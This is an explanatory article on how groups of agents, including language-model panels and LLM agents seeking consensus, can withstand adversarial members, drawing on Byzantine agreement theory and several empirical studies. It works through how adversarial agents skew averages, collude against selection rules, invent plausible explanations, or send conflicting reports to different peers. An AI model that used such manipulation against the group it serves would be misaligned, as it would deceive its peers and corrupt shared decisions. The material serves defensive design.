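The trimmed mean in the table has a breakdown point of 2/7. It drops one bad report, but if two agents report 1,000, one of those reports stays in. With honest reports of 40, 44, 46, 48 and 50, the result is 237.6. A rule that drops k reports at each end breaks down once k + 1 reports are bad.

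The median breaks down only when four of the seven reports are bad. If three agents report 1,000, the median is still an honest report because it is the fourth in order. If a fourth agent also reports 1,000, the median becomes 1,000. *RoPoLL* (2026) notes that no rule has a higher breakdown point than the median if adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the result.

These limits apply to the reports a group receives, and a small group can by chance receive too many corrupted ones. *RoPoLL* considers panels of three language models that grade answers. If each judge independently has a 50% chance of being corrupted, at least two of the three are corrupted half the time, and the median fails. Even at 20% per judge, this happens about one time in ten.

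Adversarial agents can still move the median, despite its high breakdown point. If the four honest agents report 40, 44, 46 and 48, their median is 45. Three adversarial agents that all report 100 can raise the result to 48, the highest honest report, but no further. The median is also somewhat less accurate than the mean when nothing is wrong with the reports. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10, the median of seven estimates is typically off by about 4.6, compared with 3.8 for the mean.

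### Why changing the weights doesn't help

Someone who distrusts an agent might keep the average but give that agent less weight. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that this fails against even one adversarial agent. They studied groups of computers that train a model together. Each computer proposes an adjustment to the model as a list of numbers, and a server combines the proposals.

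If the result is a weighted sum of the reports and no weight is zero, one adversarial agent can make the result any number U. It works out what the others' reports contribute to the sum, subtracts that from U, divides the remainder by its own weight, and reports the answer. For example, the six honest caps add up to 280, so to get a cap of 90 under the ordinary mean, the seventh agent reports 7 × 90 − 280 = 350. If the group cuts that agent's weight to 1% and shares the rest equally among the other six, the agent reports 4,380 instead. Only a weight of zero would stop it, and the group would first have to know which agent is adversarial.

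The proof assumes that the agent knows the other reports and can send any number. An agent that doesn't know them can still move the result very far, but it can't choose the exact value. If the scale has limits, they also restrict how far the agent can move the result.

Another idea is to choose the report closest to all the others, measured by the sum of squared distances. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two adversarial agents can defeat this rule by working together. Suppose five honest agents report 40, 44, 46, 48 and 50. One adversarial agent reports 100, which raises the mean, and its partner reports 54.7, which is the mean of all seven reports. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean, so the group chooses 54.7, a value above every honest report.

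Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant reports. If the group expects at most f adversarial agents among n, Krum adds up the squared distances from each report to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the report with the lowest total. In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each report's score depends on its three nearest neighbours. The reports of 46 and 48 tie for the lowest score, and 54.7 scores much worse. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a group of seven can allow for at most two adversarial agents.

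### Decisions with several parts

Groups often have to settle several amounts together, such as how to divide a budget among three projects. Taking the median of each amount separately can give a useless answer. If three agents each want to give the whole budget to a different project, then for each project two of the agents propose 0, so every median is 0 and no project gets any money.

The geometric median avoids this result. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and when each report is a single amount, it is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) points out that it gives each project a third in the budget example.

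We can picture each report as pulling the result towards itself. Under the mean, a report pulls harder the further away it is. Under the geometric median, every report pulls with the same strength, and the result settles where the pulls balance. Therefore, if an agent moves its report further from the result in the same direction, the result doesn't change. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) derives this property for two dimensions.

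As with the ordinary median, a minority of bad reports can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) shows that if a share α of the reports, more than half, lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within r / (2α − 1) of that point. With one bad report among seven, this limit is 1.4 times r.

The geometric median can still produce a result that no honest agent would accept. Suppose two honest agents have to divide 100 units between computing and data. One proposes 40 and 60, the other 60 and 40. A third, adversarial agent proposes 100 for each. The geometric median gives about 55.8 to each, a total of 111.5, even though both honest agents kept to the budget. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the geometric median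 doesn't satisfy convex-hull validity, which requires the result to lie within the convex hull of the honest reports. The geometric median is only guaranteed to lie within the convex hull of all the reports, including the bad ones.

The geometric median isn't strategy-proof either. An agent gains nothing by moving its report farther from the median in the same direction, but it can gain by changing the direction. Taking a separate median for each part of the decision resists this manipulation better. The geometric median also depends on the units. If one part of the decision is in hours and another is in money, switching from hours to minutes can change the result, so the group has to agree on the units before it collects any reports.

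### When the outlier is right

A rule that limits extreme reports treats a hostile agent the same way as one that knows more than the others. Suppose the seventh agent has seen a signed contract that commits the teams to paying 70 next month. It reports a cap of 90 to leave room for other spending. The other agents don't know about the contract and report 40 to 52 as before. The median is 48, the same as if the seventh agent had reported 53, so the teams can't pay what they owe. The mean is 52.9, which is also too low.

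The seventh agent could attach the contract to its report and let the others revise theirs. If the agents at 50 and 52 both move to 90, the median is still 48. If the agent at 48 moves as well, the median jumps to 90. For the median to reach 90, three of the other six agents therefore have to read the contract and accept it. This works best with evidence they can check for themselves, such as a contract in a shared archive. A plausible explanation isn't enough, since Berdoz and colleagues' adversarial agents had instructions to invent plausible explanations.

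A contractual obligation shouldn't need majority support, though, so the group could let any agent veto caps that break a hard constraint. Once it has confirmed the contract, it would rule out all caps below 70 and choose 70, the permitted cap closest to the median. But if vetoes need no proof, a single agent can control the result again. An agent that falsely claims a minimum of 100 gets a cap of 100, and if one agent claims a minimum of 70 and another a maximum of 60, no cap is left. It is safer to agree in advance which kinds of constraint justify a veto, and to have someone other than the vetoing agent verify the constraint.

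The group could also give more weight to agents with a good track record. To find a weighted median, the group adds up the weights of the reports from lowest to highest and picks the report that brings the total to half of all the weight. If the seventh agent has a weight of 3 and the others have 1 each, the cap rises only from 48 to 50. If its weight exceeds 6, the cap becomes 90, but the seventh agent then decides every cap alone, including the ones it gets wrong. Past accuracy is also a poor guide here, since the seventh agent was right about the contract only because it had seen it. For pure preferences, there is no track record to use.

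### The effective number of agents

The six agents that didn't know about the contract all made the same mistake for the same reason. Statisticians describe such shared errors with a correlation r, which is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

The effect on an average follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of n agents has an error with variance v, where the variance is the average squared error if there is no overall bias. The variance of the sum of the errors is nv, plus rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. The mean divides the sum by n, which divides the variance by n². The variance of the mean is therefore v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. A group of m independent agents would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

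m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, seven agents count as only 1.75 independent ones. If each is typically off by 10, their mean is typically off by 7.6, compared with 3.8 if they were independent. Adding agents with the same correlation soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Even a small correlation matters in a large group. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters.

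Voting has a similar limit. If seven agents each answer correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is correct about 87% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more often than not. But if the seven always give the same answer, the majority is correct only 70% of the time.

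A more robust rule can't remove a shared error. If all the estimates are 20 too low, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are also 20 too low. Trimming may make things worse, because an agent that avoids the shared error looks like an outlier.

### Shared errors in numerical estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions, before the agents had any contact with one another. Each team had 2 to 30 agents running the same model with the same instructions.

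Averaging the answers of 30 agents typically made the error only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's, and the largest improvement for any model was 5.4%. If the errors on each question had been independent and unbiased, the improvement would have been 74% to 79%. The answers to a given question did vary independently, but around a wrong value. This shared error accounted for about 91% of the variance over the whole set of questions, so 30 agents were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

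Agents on different models shared less of their error. The correlation between their errors was 0.59, which makes 30 agents equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team running on the most accurate model. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only a small part of the shared error.

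The models were fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so larger models may behave differently. Averaging also worked better when an agent's answers varied more. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, a team of 30 agents running one model reduced its error by 21.7%.

### Shared errors in votes

Kohli (2026) found a similar problem with votes among larger models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent voters.

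The majority was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

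Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the effective number rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer. Using models from different developers helped little, and the two most correlated models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

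A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels for online shops. They counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Combinations from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for those from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another set of instructions.

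Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote lost partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave every model equal weight, even though their scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. It still did much better than the average model, which scored about 0.75, and would have come fifth among the 15. The vote would therefore have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

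Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group in a sense knew the answers but voting couldn't recover them. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be correct on 98.7% of the questions.

### Memorised answers and track records

Tests on old questions can make a group look better than it is, because the models may have seen the answers in training. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven scored each forecast with the same squared penalty that Zhou and colleagues used for confidence reports.

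The averaged forecasts of five small models had a penalty 35.8% higher than those of ten larger models on the main set of 208 questions, many of which were settled before some models' training data ended. On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the penalty was only 8.9% higher. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage therefore probably came from outcomes in their training data.

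The group did poorly on the 94 newer questions. The mean forecast had a penalty of 0.313 and the median forecast 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula with a weight for each model, fitted to the older questions, did better, with a penalty of 0.241.

The formula didn't simply favour the most accurate models, although its result seems to support weighting agents by their track record. The size of a model's weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy and a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were, though with only 15 models the second figure could be due to chance. Nine of the models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the group's forecast. The formula beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

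Kohli tested the simpler method of weighting each model's vote by its past accuracy. This raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2% on the main test and made no difference on the other three. Reweighting the agents' votes changes little when most of them make the same mistakes.

### When agreement is a good sign

In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), by contrast, agreement between models was a good way to select correct answers. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers to each problem. Then Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer determined which candidate was selected.

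On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel chose the correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most common of the 12 candidates. No method of selection could have beaten the panel, because only 56.7% of the problems had a correct candidate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the panel's lead was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

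Liu measured a correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different families, only slightly below the 0.52 within one family. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.68. At 0.47, four models count as about 1.7 independent ones, so the effective number of models alone can't explain why the panel did so well.

The result of a vote also depends on whether the agents give the same wrong answer. Suppose three of seven agents solve a problem. If the other four give four different wrong answers, the correct answer wins with three votes. If they all give the same wrong answer, the correct answer loses four to three. An open-ended math problem allows many different mistakes, whereas a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong options, one of which may be especially tempting.

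Liu gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer. In its simple form, it multiplies the chance that all M models are wrong by s to the power M, where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of problems, they agree on a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time when s is 0.5 and about 13% of the time when s is 0.9. The table shows what Liu observed with four models.

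| Test | All four gave the same wrong answer | Correct when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On GPQA, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 3% of the questions. They agreed on only about 13%, so nearly a quarter of their unanimous answers were wrong. In several of these cases, they had all applied the same textbook convention where it didn't fit.

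The studies also make different comparisons. Liu mainly compares the panel with repeated answers from one model, which share more errors than answers from different models do. Kohli compares the panel with the best single model, which is harder to beat, and so do Manrique and colleagues. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability, so the results are compatible. Agreement between different models is a good guide when the models are about equally capable and make different mistakes. If one model is much better than the others and can be identified, the group should use that model. For numerical estimates, agreement means little if the agents are all biased in the same direction.

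A group can find out which situation it is in by testing its agents on questions like the ones they will face. The questions need known answers that are too recent for the models to have memorised. The group can then calculate its effective number of agents and count how often wrong answers coincide. Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective number of agents is less than half its actual size.

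The same test can help the group decide how many votes to require when one kind of mistake is worse than another, as when approving faulty software is worse than rejecting sound software. If errors were independent, requiring five approvals out of seven instead of four would make false approvals much rarer. Shared errors weaken this protection, because the fifth agent is likely to miss the same fault as the first four. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose these thresholds. It measures correlations separately for cases that deserve approval and cases that don't, since agents may share many errors in one group of cases and few in the other.

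## Working out how many adversarial agents the group can withstand

The median and the trimmed mean protect a group if a trusted collector receives one report from each agent and calculates one result for everybody. Many groups have no such collector, and each agent calculates the result itself from the others' messages. An adversarial agent can then send different reports to different agents.

Suppose six honest agents hold caps of 40, 44, 46, 48, 50 and 52, and a seventh agent reports 0 to three of them and 100 to the other three. Each honest agent takes the median of the seven numbers. The agents that received 0 get 46, and those that received 100 get 48. Both caps lie in the honest range, but the honest agents have failed to agree on one, even though they all used a robust rule correctly.

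The number of adversarial agents a group can withstand therefore depends on who can hear whom, how many amounts the decision covers, and whether agents can prove what others told them, as well as on the rule's breakdown point.

### Why three agents can't withstand one adversary

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) sets out what agents need in place of a collector. Every honest agent should end up with the same list of values, one for each member of the group, and the list should contain the true value of every honest agent. The entry for an adversarial agent can be anything, as long as it is the same in every honest agent's list. Each honest agent can then take the median and get the same cap.

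To build the list, each agent in turn sends its value to the others. Each time, all honest receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is honest, it must be the value the sender sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* why this is impossible for three agents if one may be adversarial. In their example, a commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. The equivalent here is a sender that passes a cap of either 40 or 60 to two receivers, P and Q, which can also talk to each other.

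1. Suppose the sender is honest and sends 40 to both. Q is adversarial and tells P, "The sender told me 60." P must settle on 40, because that is what an honest sender sent.
2. Now suppose the sender is adversarial and sends 40 to P and 60 to Q. Q is honest and truthfully tells P that it received 60. P has exactly the same messages as when Q was lying, so it must again settle on 40.
3. Q is in the mirror-image position. It has 60 from the sender and hears from P that the sender said 40. For all Q knows, the sender is honest and P is lying, so Q must settle on 60.
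4. With the adversarial sender, the two honest receivers therefore settle on 40 and 60, and agreement fails.

Further discussion between P and Q doesn't help, because an adversarial agent can keep its story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that the three agents fail however many rounds they have.

The result extends to larger groups. Let N be the number of agents and B the number of adversarial agents that the group has to withstand. Suppose some procedure allowed 3B agents to withstand B adversaries. Three agents could then each simulate a third of this larger group. If one of the three were adversarial, only B of the simulated agents would misbehave, so the procedure would still work, and the three agents would have done something impossible. The group therefore needs

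N ≥ 3B + 1

Honest agents must outnumber adversarial ones by more than two to one. Four agents can therefore withstand one adversary, six can still withstand only one, and seven can withstand two.

Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower this requirement. Lamport and colleagues imagine generals who only have to attack within 10 minutes of one another. If three generals could manage this despite a traitor, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settles on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other and copy its decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two honest lieutenants would have times within 10 minutes of each other, so they could never make opposite decisions. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement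 despite a traitor, which is impossible.

### How four agents manage it

Pease and colleagues give a procedure for four agents, one of which may be adversarial. In the first round, the agents exchange their values. In the second, each agent passes on what the others told it. Each agent then has three reports of every other agent's value, one direct and two relayed. It records the value that at least two of the reports share, or an agreed default if all three differ.

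Suppose agent 4 is adversarial and tells agent 1 that its cap is 100 and agents 2 and 3 that it is 0. Once the honest agents have shared what agent 4 told them, each has one report of 100 and two of 0, so they all record 0. Agent 4 can also lie about the others. If agent 1 has a cap of 40, agent 2 hears 40 from agent 1 directly, 40 through agent 3, and perhaps 90 through agent 4, so it still records 40.

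Larger groups need B + 1 rounds, in which agents relay what others relayed to them, so the number of messages grows quickly. With seven agents and two possible adversaries, the procedure of Lamport and colleagues takes 156 messages to pass on one agent's value, or 1,092 for all seven. Ordinary software should send these messages, because the proof requires honest agents to relay values exactly, and a language model that paraphrases or miscopies a number counts as faulty.

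### Signatures and shared logs

The three-agent argument works only if Q can misreport what the sender said. Digital signatures prevent this. A signature is a piece of data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check, so Q can't claim that the sender said 60 unless the sender signed a 60.

An adversarial sender can still sign both a 40 and a 60. But P and Q will show each other the signed messages, see that the sender contradicted itself, and apply the same fallback. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let the honest agents obtain identical lists, however many adversaries there are.

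Even when all the agents have the same list, they can make a bad decision, because adversarial agents control the median if they supply most of the entries. Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues says that 2B + 1 agents are enough to withstand B adversaries when messages are signed. Keeping the median in the honest range requires the same number. A group of three can then withstand one adversary, and a group of five can withstand two. But a signature only proves which agent sent a value, so an agent can still sign a cap that it doesn't want.

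A simpler solution is to have a trusted program keep one log that every agent reads. This brings back the collector, so the group depends on that program. Lamport and colleagues warn that reading from the same source doesn't guarantee reading the same value. In their example, a faulty device puts a borderline signal on a shared wire, and some processors read it as a 0 and others as a 1. Language-model agents could have the same problem with an ambiguous message. If an agent writes "50, or 60 if the contract allows it", some readers may take its cap to be 50 and others 60. To prevent this, the log should accept only a single number in a fixed field.

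### Moving closer round by round

Agents that can accept nearly equal values don't need to build identical lists. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) proposed a simpler method, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a trimmed mean of everyone's latest values. It works whenever N is at least 3B + 1 and messages arrive within a known time.

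In each round, every agent:

1. sends its current value to all the agents, including itself;
2. fills in a default for any agent that sent nothing usable;
3. drops the B lowest and the B highest values;
4. takes a mean of what is left as its new value.

If B is 1, the agent averages all the values that remain after trimming. If B is larger, it averages only the lowest remaining value and every B-th value after it. For example, with seven agents and B = 2, three values remain, and the agent averages the lowest and the highest.

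Suppose three honest agents hold 40, 48 and 56. In every round, a fourth agent reports 100 to the first and 0 to the other two. The table compares this method with a plain mean.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 40, 48, 56 | 61, 36, 36 | 58.25, 33.25, 33.25 |
| Spread | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | 40, 48, 56 | 52, 44, 44 | 48, 44, 44 |
| Spread | 16 | 8 | 4 |

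Under the plain mean, the agent that received 100 averages 40, 48, 56 and 100 and gets 61. The others average 0, 40, 48 and 56 and get 36. Both results lie outside the honest agents' original range of 40 to 56, and the spread stays at 25 as long as the adversarial agent keeps sending 100 to one agent and 0 to the others. Under the trimmed mean, the agent that received 100 drops the 100 and the 40, then averages 48 and 56 to get 52. The others drop the 0 and the 56, then average 40 and 48 to get 44.

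Trimming keeps every new value in the honest range because there are at most B bad values, so any that survives has an honest value at or below it and another at or above it. The spread shrinks because any two honest agents' lists differ in at most B entries. In the example, all the lists contain 40, 48 and 56 and differ only in the fourth number.

Dolev and colleagues proved that the spread at least halves in each round and falls faster when adversaries are rarer. With seven agents and only one adversary, it drops to a fifth or less each round. They also showed that no averaging function that always stays within the range of honest values can guarantee a faster reduction in a single round.

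The agents also need to know when to stop. Each agent uses the range of the values it received in the first round to calculate how many rounds will bring that range below the tolerance. In the example, the agent that received 100 has values from 40 to 100, a range of 60. Halving 60 six times brings it below 1, so six rounds are enough to get the honest caps within one point of each other. An adversarial agent can prolong the process by sending a huge number in the first round, but a report of a million raises the total only to about 20 rounds, and limits on the scale prevent even that increase.

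Rounding doesn't turn approximate agreement into exact agreement. Caps of 47.4 and 47.6 are close, but one rounds to 47 and the other to 48. If software rejects payments above the cap, the agents may need the exact procedure with its relayed messages.

The approximate method is more forgiving in other respects. An agent that crashes can rejoin by sending any value and averaging as usual. B therefore limits only how many agents are faulty at the same time, and different agents can fail at different times. Dolev and colleagues' version for messages that can take arbitrarily long needs more than five times as many agents as adversaries, because an agent can't tell whether a silent agent is slow or has failed.

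### When agents hear only some of the others

In every procedure so far except the shared log, each agent hears directly from every other agent. In a large system, agents may exchange messages with only a few neighbours, and trimming can then prevent agreement even if no agent is adversarial.

Suppose eight agents sit at the corners of a cube, and each hears only the three agents it shares an edge with. The four on the top face hold 40 and the four on the bottom face hold 56. To guard against one adversary, each agent drops the lowest and highest values it receives and averages the remaining value with its own. An agent on the top face hears 40 and 40 from its own face and 56 from below. It drops the 56 and one of the 40s, and stays at 40. The agents on the bottom face stay at 56 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree.

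Vaidya, Tseng and Liang found the exact condition that rules out such standoffs in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012). Suppose we set aside up to B agents as possible adversaries and divide the rest into two camps, with or without a neutral group between them. However we do this, at least one camp must contain an agent that hears from at least B + 1 agents outside the camp, not counting those set aside. If an agent hears from at most B outsiders, they could all be adversarial, so it can't safely move towards them. If this is true of every agent in both camps, neither camp ever moves.

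The condition implies that N must be at least 3B + 1 and that every agent must hear from at least 2B + 1 others, but meeting both requirements isn't enough. Vaidya and colleagues describe seven agents in a circle, each of which sends its value to everyone except the agent just before it, so every agent hears from five of the six others. Seven agents could withstand two adversaries if they could all message each other directly, but this network can't. If agents 5 and 6 are adversarial, agents 0 and 2 can stay at one value while agents 1, 3 and 4 stay at another.

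Some networks with far fewer links do satisfy the condition. In one design, 2B + 1 core agents all exchange messages with one another, and every other agent exchanges messages with the whole core. With seven agents and one possible adversary, this takes 15 two-way links, compared with 21 if every agent is linked to every other.

Engineers often use a related measure called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) reports that trimming works in any (2F + 1)-robust network in which no honest agent has more than F adversarial neighbours. A large network can therefore contain many adversaries if they are spread out. The requirement can't be relaxed to 2F-robustness, since *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches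 for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which the agents fail to agree.

### Why decisions with more parts need more agents

If a decision has several amounts, the result should lie within the convex hull of the honest proposals, which means that it should be some weighted average of them. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved that exact agreement on d amounts, with messages arriving on time and every agent able to reach every other, is possible if and only if

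N ≥ max(3B + 1, (d + 1)B + 1)

Dividing a budget among three projects shows why extra agents are needed. Here d is 2, because the amounts for two projects determine the third. Suppose three agents each propose giving the whole budget to a different project, and any one of them may be adversarial. If the agent that favours project 1 is the adversary, both honest proposals give project 1 nothing, so the result must give it nothing too. The same reasoning applies to projects 2 and 3. Because the group doesn't know which agent is adversarial, a safe result would have to give nothing to all three projects, which would leave the budget undivided. A fourth agent makes a safe division possible.

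With eleven projects there are ten free amounts, and eleven agents can get stuck in the same way, so the group needs twelve agents to withstand a single adversary. Signatures and trusted collectors don't remove this requirement, because the agents can get stuck even when they all have the same list of proposals.

The table gives the smallest group that meets each condition. It assumes that every agent can hear every other.

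| Type of agreement | Condition | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount | 3B + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| One amount, with signatures | 2B + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One amount, approximate, unlimited delays (Dolev and colleagues' method) | 5B + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Ten amounts, exact | 11B + 1 | 12 | 23 |
| Ten amounts, approximate, unlimited delays | 12B + 1 | 13 | 25 |

*Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (Vaidya, 2013) considers agents that must agree on several numbers at once when some pairs of agents have no direct link. It proves one condition that a network must meet for this to work and a stronger one that is always enough. The paper doesn't settle the case of networks that meet only the first condition.

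A group can avoid needing the extra agents by settling each amount separately, but the amounts may then add up to a budget that no mixture of honest proposals would produce, such as the one that gives every project nothing. The group may do better to settle fewer amounts, for instance by first agreeing on fixed shares for most of the projects and leaving only the total open.

### Language-model agents with and without a filter

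These theorems apply to agents that follow an exact procedure. Anand and Pappas tested what happens when the honest agents are language models that choose their own next number. They used 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, and added varying numbers of adversarial ones. In each round, every agent saw the numbers the others had proposed in the previous round but nothing earlier. The honest agents had instructions to move towards the bulk of the other proposals.

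With 15 honest agents, the condition N ≥ 3B + 1 allows up to seven adversaries, for a total of 22 agents. In the main test, which ran 30 trials for each number of adversaries, the honest agents often failed to agree well below that limit, and they failed more often as adversaries were added.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter based on the method of Dolev and colleagues. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, the filter removed the B lowest and the B highest. The agent still chose its own number from what was left. With the filter, the honest agents reached consensus in nearly all trials.

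They repeated the comparison at different settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Each figure in the table comes from only 10 trials.

| Temperature | No adversaries, no filter | Two, no filter | Two, with filter | Four, no filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

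More rounds didn't reliably help the unfiltered groups. With six adversaries, they never reached consensus in 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two, they succeeded in 40%, 70% and 20% of trials respectively. Twenty rounds are unlikely to be so much better than 30, and these swings show how little 10 trials can establish. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered groups is large in every test with adversaries on the fully connected network, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

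In practice, nobody knows B exactly. Anand and Pappas therefore also set the filter to remove six values from each end when there were zero, two or four adversaries. The filtered groups reached consensus in all 10 trials in every case, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% for unfiltered groups.

The result with no adversaries suggests that the filter also helps agents converge when there are no hostile values to remove. Once it has dropped twelve of about fifteen proposals, every agent sees only a few numbers close to the middle and has little left to disagree about. Some of the failures without the filter therefore happened because the agents were poor at converging, despite instructions on how to do so, and not because of adversaries.

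The filter made less difference on a network where agents heard only some of the others. Anand and Pappas checked every possible division of that network and found that it satisfied Vaidya and colleagues' condition for up to four adversaries. With four or fewer, the agents usually reached consensus even without the filter, which Anand and Pappas attribute to the network's density.

### Why the failures don't contradict the theorem

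The condition N ≥ 3B + 1 guarantees only that a procedure exists by which honest agents can agree. Agents that are given a general instruction to agree, and then choose numbers as they see fit, may still fail to do so. The unfiltered agents had enough honest members but no suitable procedure.

The filtered groups also kept reaching consensus beyond seven adversaries, where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that beyond the limit some adversary can defeat any given procedure. These adversaries were far from the worst possible. They pushed towards the ends of the scale, and the filter removes extreme values. They also didn't know about the filter, and each sent the same number to everybody, so they couldn't make the attack that the three-agent argument relies on.

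The near-perfect results are therefore evidence about weak adversaries and a small model. The filter guarantees only that the numbers an honest agent sees lie in the honest range, and a model could still propose a number outside it. If a group needs the theorem's guarantee, ordinary code should both trim the list and average the numbers that remain. The language models can still supply the initial proposals and the reasons behind them.

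### Choosing an answer without a leader

Agreeing on a number between 0 and 50 is a simplified task. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* applies the same ideas to choosing the best answer to a question. Its system, DecentLLMs, was a response to earlier designs in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. In those designs, an adversarial leader can waste a round, and several in a row can cause long delays. A mediocre answer may also pass if enough voters have worse answers of their own.

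DecentLLMs has no leader. Worker agents answer the question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast procedure that prevents an evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients. Each evaluator takes the geometric median of the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the best result. DecentLLMs assumes that messages arrive in time and that most agents in each group are honest.

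On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs chose the correct answer 71 times. Two leader-based methods got 64 and 50, depending on whether a proposal needed two thirds of the votes or a simple majority. But the experimenters assumed, without running those votes, that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list, roughly the lowest rank that could still pass. A typical leader might do better. The speed test also assumed the worst case for the leader-based methods, with adversarial agents leading consecutive rounds. The leader-based methods' delays grew steadily with the number of adversaries, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds throughout.

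The experimenters tested DecentLLMs on one question with eight honest evaluators running on different models. They then added adversarial evaluators that gave 100 points to an adversarial worker's answer and 0 to all others. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six adversarial evaluators, but chose the adversarial worker's answer with seven.

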